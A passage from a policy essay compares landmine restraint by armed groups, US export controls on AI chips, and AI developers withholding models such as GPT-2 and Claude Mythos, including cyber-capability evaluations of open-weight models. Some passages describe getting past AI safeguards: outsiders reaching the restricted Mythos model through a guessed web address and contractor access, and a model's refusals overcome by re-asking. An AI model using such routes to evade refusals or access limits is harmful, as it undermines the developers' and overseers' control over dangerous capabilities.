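The criminal groups probably use few mines because they have less need for them, not out of restraint. Mines are most useful for keeping an army out of an area, which matters less to a gang that mainly wants to move cocaine along a road. The distinction between gangs and guerrillas isn't perfect, since many of the guerrillas also live off the drug trade.

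### The mines that remain

Armed groups laid new mines in at least 13 countries between mid-2024 and October 2025, and ten of those countries belong to the treaty. No group made a new promise to stop in that period. The 2026 edition of the campaign's report lists much the same countries, including Colombia, India, Mali, Nigeria and Togo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

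Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10% more than in 2024. Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria 1,602. The total is a poor measure of whether the ban is working, because it includes casualties from old mines and unexploded shells. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, largely because refugees were returning to contaminated land after the war.

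Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which armed groups can no longer steal or buy, and most former producers have closed their production lines. This has presumably reduced the number of factory-made mines in circulation and forced some groups to do more work, but a group can still make a mine from a battery, a detonator, some explosive and a pressure plate. In 2024, homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties, while factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540.

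### The states that left

The first members to leave the treaty were prosperous democracies, not the governments usually accused of breaking rules. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland announced similar plans two weeks later. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The four ministers argued that the military threat had grown and that their forces needed to be free to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern edge. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate threat but wanted to be able to prepare for one.

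The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Lebanon has since joined, bringing the membership to 162. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland intends to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

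The military case for leaving the treaty was weaker than the ministers suggested. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said more modern weapons could do the same job better and minefields need constant watching. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could defend itself without withdrawing. Three months later both governments chose to leave. Politicians may have wanted to reassure voters and warn Moscow, or may have judged the threat differently from their generals.

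Ukraine, which is still a member, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty does not allow this, and Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new mines, some of which it drops from drones. Ukraine was fighting an enemy that accepted no such limits, and in the summer of 2023 deep Russian minefields, which mixed antipersonnel and anti-tank mines, had helped to stop its counteroffensive.

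This history is good evidence for people who doubt voluntary restraint, though it doesn't support their usual picture of who defects. Russia's refusal to join did little harm to the treaty for two decades. Once Russia invaded a neighbour and used mines on a huge scale, countries that had kept their promises concluded that it was too dangerous to continue. Some rebels with no legal obligation gave up mines, while governments with courts and free newspapers took them back. Their fears and aims seem to have mattered more than whether anyone could hold them to account.

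### Who resembles the signatories

The armed groups most likely to give up mines wanted recognition or local support, were harmed by mines themselves, had commanders their fighters obeyed, and could fight without them. Few of the unaccountable actors discussed in the AI debate fit that description.

A ransomware gang wants money and anonymity. It has no population to please and no hope of a seat at the United Nations, and its victims are usually strangers in another country. Many gangs rent their software to outside hackers whom they barely control. After one such hacker attacked a Toronto children's hospital in December 2022, the LockBit gang apologised, said he had broken its rules, and gave the hospital a free tool to unlock its files. Other hackers using LockBit's software later attacked hospitals. The gang may have been worried about its reputation or the police, but it was only offering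 to spare a type of victim, and it had no reason to give up the software it made money from.

North Korea already has the international recognition that a separatist movement wants, and the discipline to carry out a promise. It shows no sign of caring about the stigma of mines. It has been laying them along its border with South Korea and, reportedly to prevent defections and smuggling, along its border with China. In 2024 it kept laying them after explosions killed and injured its own soldiers. Foreign governments would have to offer it something it values more than approval.

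Terrorist groups vary more. One that hopes to govern territory has some of the same reasons to listen as the groups that signed, including the risk that a pathogen, like a mine, could kill its own supporters. A cult that wants to end the world has none of these reasons.

The closest AI parallel to the armed groups that gave up landmines would be a separatist army that already uses AI in its weapons. It might promise not to use drones that choose human targets by themselves. That could save lives, but such an army trains no frontier models, so its promise would do little to reassure a company considering a pause.

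Checking a promise about AI would also be harder, because a group that runs a downloaded model on a laptop leaves much less evidence than one that lays mines. An exploded mine leaves a crater and often an injured person, and Geneva Call's staff can walk through a village and ask what happened.

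## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls do not depend on the cooperation of those they target. Since October 2022 the United States has used its export laws to keep the most powerful AI chips from China, and similar bans cover Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies such as Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, must comply, so their restraint is not voluntary. The governments, however, are acting voluntarily, much as the nuclear suppliers did after 1975. No treaty requires the United States to give up these sales, or the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, as both do.

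### Why chips are the bottleneck

Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, while running it takes only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, but there is no dispute that training a model takes far more chips than running it.

Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies supply almost all the specialized memory. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so Barnett expects governments to find it much easier to monitor new production than to trace chips already sold.

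Someone who can't get thousands of chips can't build a frontier model, but may still be able to run one. The weights of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte. A server with eight B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, has more than two terabytes of fast memory, so a single machine can hold one. A shortage of chips therefore won't stop anyone from using a model they have downloaded or stolen, but it limits how many copies they can run at once and how long each can work on a hard problem.

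The number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability also falls every year as programmers find more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The wait for someone with too few chips is roughly:

**years = log(chips needed today ÷ chips available) ÷ log(yearly improvement)**

A country with 1,000 chips that wanted to train a model that needs 100,000 today would have to wait for training to become 100 times more efficient. That would take a little over four years if efficiency triples each year, and just over one year if it increases sixtyfold each year. By then the leader will have a stronger model. These estimates assume that the country learns about the better methods and trains for as long as the leader did.

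A follower may also need fewer chips than the leader did. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. The model came close to the best American models when it was released in December 2024. The reported figure excludes earlier experiments, and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 older chips before the controls began. Even so, Barnett's range fits a company at the frontier better than one a year behind it.

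### From the 2022 ban to the rules of November 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued rules to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips that exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023 BIS tightened the rules and extended them to the slower versions.

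In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a plan to license chip sales to most of the world. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes it as an attempt to keep the technology from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. The plan also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, while exempting open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan.

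Sales to China then partly reopened. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's previous generation, and began considering them case by case. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff, tests by an outside laboratory, and a volume cap of half of American sales. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the government still presumed that it would refuse anyone passing chips on to China from a third country.

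*Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, on the Ukrainian site izvestia.kiev.ua, reports that the US approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that China then limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive says the company sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, but she did not explain why.

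Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes in the current rules, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. They also need one if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

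The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for roughly 15,800 units. A data centre can therefore rent about 760 H100s to such customers without a licence, which is enough to run models for a great many people but not to train a frontier model.

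The same rule formally abolished the export category for model weights. Officials can still intervene in individual cases, as they did when they made Anthropic suspend its best models in June. But the standing controls now cover chips and not finished models, even though a criminal group needs the models and has little need for the chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did so in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range matters more than the middle estimate, because the low end would supply one frontier training run by Barnett's lower figure, while the high end would supply several by his higher one. The Financial Times later found evidence that dealers had sold at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips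 in China in three months of 2025.

Chip smugglers use methods similar to those of the Khan network. They buy through front companies, give a false destination and send the goods through a third country. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 older chips through Malaysia, partly through a firm that claimed to deal in property. The next month a Texas businessman's guilty plea became public. He had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and prosecutors said workers in the wider scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy machines.

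American prosecutors can do little about the shops in China that sell export-banned servers. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* describes how a Washington Post reporter at an electronics market in Shenzhen got a quote of about $3 million for a server with eight B300s after a conversation and a few phone calls. Sellers at other stalls asked up to $3.4 million for the machine, which costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the same investigation, says that Chinese law does not forbid these sales. One trader said the price had been $2 million two months earlier and had risen as Washington tightened its controls.

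Renting computing power abroad was simpler for Chinese companies than smuggling chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips because data centres there could rent computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips. This seemed legal, as earlier official advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) was that renting out computing power was not an export. The US government now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited much of it.

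Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP, the think tank that estimated the American lead in computing power, expected rented foreign chips to supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The new rule may prevent that, but data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so nobody could measure the rule's effect at the end of the year. A bill to give the government clearer power over rented chips had passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 but was not yet law, which leaves the rule open to a challenge in court.

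The effect of export controls depends heavily on whether the government enforces them. The Singapore company Megaspeed reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, and American officials suspect it of diverting some to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and that in November 2026 the treasury secretary was still accusing the department of acting too late. President Trump suggested that the department may have delayed to avoid a quarrel with China. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the department added no one to its main trade blacklist in the first half of 2026. When the new rule came out, BIS (2026) made the unusual admission that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

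### What the shortage has done to Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers complain of a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In a technical report of December 2025, DeepSeek blamed gaps in its new model's general knowledge on a smaller amount of training. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, whereas American companies could devote a great deal to research. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking them within three to five years.

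These people had some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses a weaker product. Black-market prices are stronger evidence of a shortage, because buyers would not pay five or six times the American price for chips that were easy to get. Still, ChinaTalk estimates that the shortage has left Chinese laboratories only six to seven months behind, partly because distillation makes up for some of the missing computing power.

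The controls may also have been less successful than they appear. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which Chinese companies are not allowed to buy. If he is right, the leading Chinese laboratories got the chips they most needed by smuggling or renting them, and the shortage mainly affected everyone else. That would be a poor result for a policy aimed at the leaders, but the shortage could still matter a good deal to weaker buyers.

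### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has the most computing power of the three. In 2021, before Western companies left, the internet company Yandex built the country's most powerful supercomputer with 1,592 of Nvidia's best chips. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, which also develops AI models, said in 2023 that these chips were the hardest hardware to replace. Russia has since found other suppliers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 high-end servers in five months. If each had carried eight AI chips, the shipments would have contained almost 9,000 chips, close to Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model.

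Russia can also buy chips in China. A trader in Shenzhen told the Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) reports that another seller was offering Russian buyers servers it claimed were ready to ship, though the advertisement doesn't show that any were sold. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports one dealer's claim that the November rule caused a surge in sales of B300s. If data centres that can no longer rent chips to Chinese companies sell them to whoever will pay, a rule aimed at China could increase the supply of chips to Russia.

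Even so, Russian companies have not produced a frontier model. In 2025 Yandex started training one of its main models from the weights of a Chinese open-weight model rather than from scratch, as one would expect of a developer short of chips.

Iran has much less. It unveiled its fastest known supercomputer, Simorgh, in 2021, with a speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion operations a second. One server containing eight H100s can roughly match that on the same kind of calculation. Iranian buyers have presumably added to this since, judging by the trader in Shenzhen, but no public estimate suggests they own thousands of modern chips.

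Very little is known about North Korea's access to AI chips. The UN Security Council banned sales of nearly all machinery and electronics to the country in 2017. A South Korean research institute reported in 2025 that North Korean scientists were working with an Nvidia gaming graphics card. Nobody outside the country has identified a large AI data centre there, but North Korean workers in China and Russia could use computers abroad, and satellite images would not show who was using them.

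### Who could pay for frontier training

The prices in Shenzhen give a rough idea of what an outsider would have to spend. The figures below cover only the servers, not the building, electricity or engineers. A buyer who wanted thousands of servers would probably drive the price up further.

| Number of B300 chips | Cost in the United States | Cost in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| 8, enough to run a large model | $500,000–600,000 | $3–3.4 million |
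| 10,000 | $625–750 million | $3.8–4.3 billion |
| 100,000 | $6.3–7.5 billion | $38–43 billion |

In February 2025, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, its largest known theft. At those prices, the money would have bought at most 4,000 chips, even if North Korea had been able to spend all of it. Power would be a problem too. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips needs around 200 megawatts, which is about 7% of North Korea's electricity generation, according to South Korean estimates. A smaller project is feasible. Around 900 B300s, which would cost about $350 million in Shenzhen, could probably repeat the final training run for DeepSeek's V3. But the resulting model would only match the best free models of late 2024, and North Korea can download better ones for free.

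Criminal groups mostly have far less to spend. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calculated that victims paid ransomware gangs worldwide about $1.25 billion in 2023, a record at the time. That would have bought about 3,000 chips if the gangs had pooled the money and spent it all on smuggled servers.

The very largest fraudsters may be an exception. In October 2025 American prosecutors sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin from Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, whom they accused of running compounds where captive workers defrauded people online. The company denied the accusation. In theory, that sum would have paid for more than 35,000 chips, even at Shenzhen prices. But online fraudsters probably have little reason to buy them, because they need only a chatbot that writes convincing messages. A large data centre is also difficult to hide and needs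 engineers whom a legitimate company would pay very well.

Chip controls hardly affect a gang, which can rent the few chips it needs to run a model for a few dollars an hour, in its own name or someone else's. The November rule depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so a gang with a false identity in a permitted country would not raise suspicion on those grounds. The controls matter more for a sanctioned state, because they make a frontier project several times more expensive and create the same risk of exposure that Khan's customers faced.

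### Whether the controls build up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the controls are self-defeating because Chinese companies that can't buy American chips buy Chinese ones, and the money pays for better designs and factories. In May 2025 he called the policy a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He wanted to sell more chips in China, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Huawei, the telecommunications company that makes China's best-known AI chips, gained customers it would not otherwise have had.

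Defenders of the controls usually reply that China would have tried to build its own chip industry anyway. It set up a large national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. When Washington offered to allow sales of the H200 again in 2026, Beijing restricted purchases to protect its own industry, which suggests that China would pursue domestic chips even without an embargo.

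Chinese chipmakers also need advanced equipment, as well as customers, to make good chips. China still cannot buy ASML's best machines, and the controls on chipmaking equipment hold back Huawei's suppliers, while the controls on chips limit its competitors' sales. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was making millions of better ones. The Financial Times reported that summer that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's for training while keeping Huawei's for running the model. Controls on machines look more durable than controls on finished chips, because a smuggler can carry a server in a van, whereas ASML's most advanced machines fill several cargo planes and need the manufacturer's engineers to keep them working.

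*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that would have to join a later agreement. If China becomes a major producer of AI chips, Russia, Iran and North Korea will have a supplier that Washington doesn't control, as Pakistan did when China helped it build a nuclear bomb. For now, Chinese companies can't get enough chips for themselves, so they have few to spare.

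## AI developers that held back their models

A criminal group can run a finished model on a few rented chips, so it depends more on which models developers release than on which chips Nvidia is allowed to sell. Two companies have held back finished models long enough for others to see what followed. OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. Anthropic has restricted its strongest hacking model since April 2026, and OpenAI put similar limits on GPT-6 Astra that September.

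### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it and could write a plausible news story several paragraphs long. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

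Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language software mostly objected to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity.

OpenAI had described its method, so others could train their own version of GPT-2 without the weights. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. That month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published a full-size copy. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of computing, which Google provided. The students argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tool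 for detecting machine-written text.

Before that, several developers had followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team and the company Hugging Face held back their largest models, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs released only a version about as large as those already public. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a full-size copy and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he also conceded that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. This is about as clear a case as AI has produced of one developer's restraint influencing others. It influenced people who published under their own names and were willing to discuss the matter, but two students who disagreed were enough to put a full-size model online.

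When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people surveyed found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the smaller version already available (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72), so withholding the full model was protecting very little. OpenAI also acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

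GPT-2 is better evidence of how the cost of copying a model limits a delay than of how much harm a delay can prevent, because the model was too weak to show the latter. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger, and about two years passed before researchers outside a few companies could get the weights of a comparable model, Meta's OPT-175B. Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, found that only well-funded companies and their partners had built such models, even though cheaper chips, published research and free software had cut the cost considerably. The cost of matching a given model continues to fall over time. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that he could train a model of GPT-2's standard in three hours for about $73. The original had cost OpenAI $43,000, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72*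 (2026).

### Who got Mythos and Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the company limited access because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted the software industry to have time to prepare before less careful developers had anything similar.

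The first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. By then, the slowest steps were checking the reports, telling the software's maintainers, and getting repairs written and installed.

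Later versions of Mythos are still available only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking. Similarly, when OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the full capability for a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Both companies have moved from withholding a whole model to withholding some of its capabilities, which loses them fewer sales.

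The restriction on Mythos Preview failed within hours. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on the chat service Discord guessed the model's web address on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and used that access, according to Fortune (2026), and the group knew something of Anthropic's habits from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group was still using the model about two weeks later, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

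The group had gained access to an account but not to the model's weights, so Anthropic could still monitor its servers and cut off access. But if a few curious people could get in by guesswork on the first day, a government's hackers might have got in with less chance of being noticed.

### How soon others had the same ability

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest it had tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family.

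Anthropic's restriction therefore gave it sole possession of this level of skill for about two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and kept the weights, so a criminal still had to get past the model's refusals and risk losing the account. The open-weight models came later. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

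| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | 11 | 0 |

Whether Kimi K3 had caught up depends on what an attacker needs. A gang that can try a thousand weakly defended companies may be content with a model that succeeds one time in ten, but an attacker with a single target needs a more reliable one. In a second test, the models had to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

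The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Criminals may therefore find that the stronger models refuse to help them and that they have to use a weaker one.

In August, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai writes in its description of *GLM-5.3* that this ability had grown "faster than we expected" during the last stage of training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then published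 the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, and Z.ai's delay looks like a small example of that. Z.ai may also have had its own reasons, such as avoiding trouble with Beijing. Two weeks is enough to run some tests and warn a few software companies, but most organisations take longer to install an update.

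### What the measurements of follower lag measure

Most estimates of follower lag use roughly the same calculation:

**lag = follower's release date − release date of the first closed model that was at least as good**

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies it to an index of general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was already at 60. The lag says how long ago the leaders stood where the follower stands now, and nothing about how long the follower will need to cover the remaining nine points. It also starts from the day a company releases a model, although the company may have been using it internally for months.

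The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Individual scores are fairly uncertain, though an average over several models is steadier. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, scored 151.6, a little below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months before. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which extends from just below GPT-5, then eight months old, to just above GPT-5.5, which appeared three days later.

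Tests can also overstate the followers' abilities, because developers know which tests people watch and can train their models for them. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, suspects that a popular index makes the followers look closer to the frontier than they are, though it expects them to stay close in programming.

AISI measured models' hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, of which 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience and 8 required at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from about five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline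 estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is, because V4-Pro did worse on that attack than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when released.

AISI trusts its short tasks more than its simulated attacks because it has far fewer simulated attacks. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, as a determined attacker would. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but asking again was enough to overcome the refusal.

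The American evaluator CAISI found a different pattern for GLM-5.2, which lagged less in hacking than in general ability. Its hacking ability matched that of a model from February 2026, four months earlier, while its general ability matched that of one from December 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

| Estimate | Ability | Months behind |
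|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 of June 2026 | General | 6 |
| AISI, for models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 of June 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the organisations used different tests and different models. AISI's two rows are the most comparable, and they suggest that the gap in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's latest figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened since. Its estimate of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. If Epoch is right, no open-weight model had fully matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, half a year after Anthropic announced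 it.

All these estimates concern models that need a powerful server. A person with a single gaming graphics card has to wait longer, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card matched the frontier within a year. Price is even less of an obstacle. One full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### How followers catch up

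A developer can catch up by doing its own research, copying published or leaked ideas, distilling a stronger model, or stealing that model's weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the first three methods for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

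Much of the Chinese companies' capability comes from their own research, but that research doesn't obviously help them narrow the gap with the leaders. Leading American companies can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. A shortage of chips encourages companies to find more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has invented several, but when it publishes them, its richer competitors can use them too.

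Copying ideas can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies had their own version within months. Part of what they learned from o1 was that such a model could be built. But Epoch doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, because the copier has to find out which ideas work and then spend months on training while the leader keeps advancing.

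Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Epoch guesses that it cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. It doesn't take an enormous amount of text. About 4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, were enough to pass on much of the skill of DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller copies perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation also can't pass on everything, because models learn long chains of reasoning partly through their own trial and error.

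Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same charge against Moonshot over Kimi K3. DeepSeek had already faced suspicion over OpenAI's models, and in 2025 its researchers said that they had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages they collected contained some text written by other companies' models. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since the accusers want tighter controls on their competitors and the accused want credit for their own work.

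The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation that it was distilled from Claude. Claude's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of hacking. If that happened, the safeguards had a supply effect by slowing a follower in the skill that Anthropic wanted to withhold. But GLM-5.2 is evidence against a general pattern, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

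In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports that people around the Chinese laboratories describe another form of borrowing, in which DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the other companies improve it with further training. In *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Sequoia Capital also credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and thinks distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch. Sequoia invests in American AI companies, which may colour its view. Its account is compatible with IFP's estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap.

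Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say how much theft of weights contributes. Theft would be the fastest way to obtain a model, because the thief skips training. The best-documented losses were leaks by people who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models. Neither was a frontier model. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

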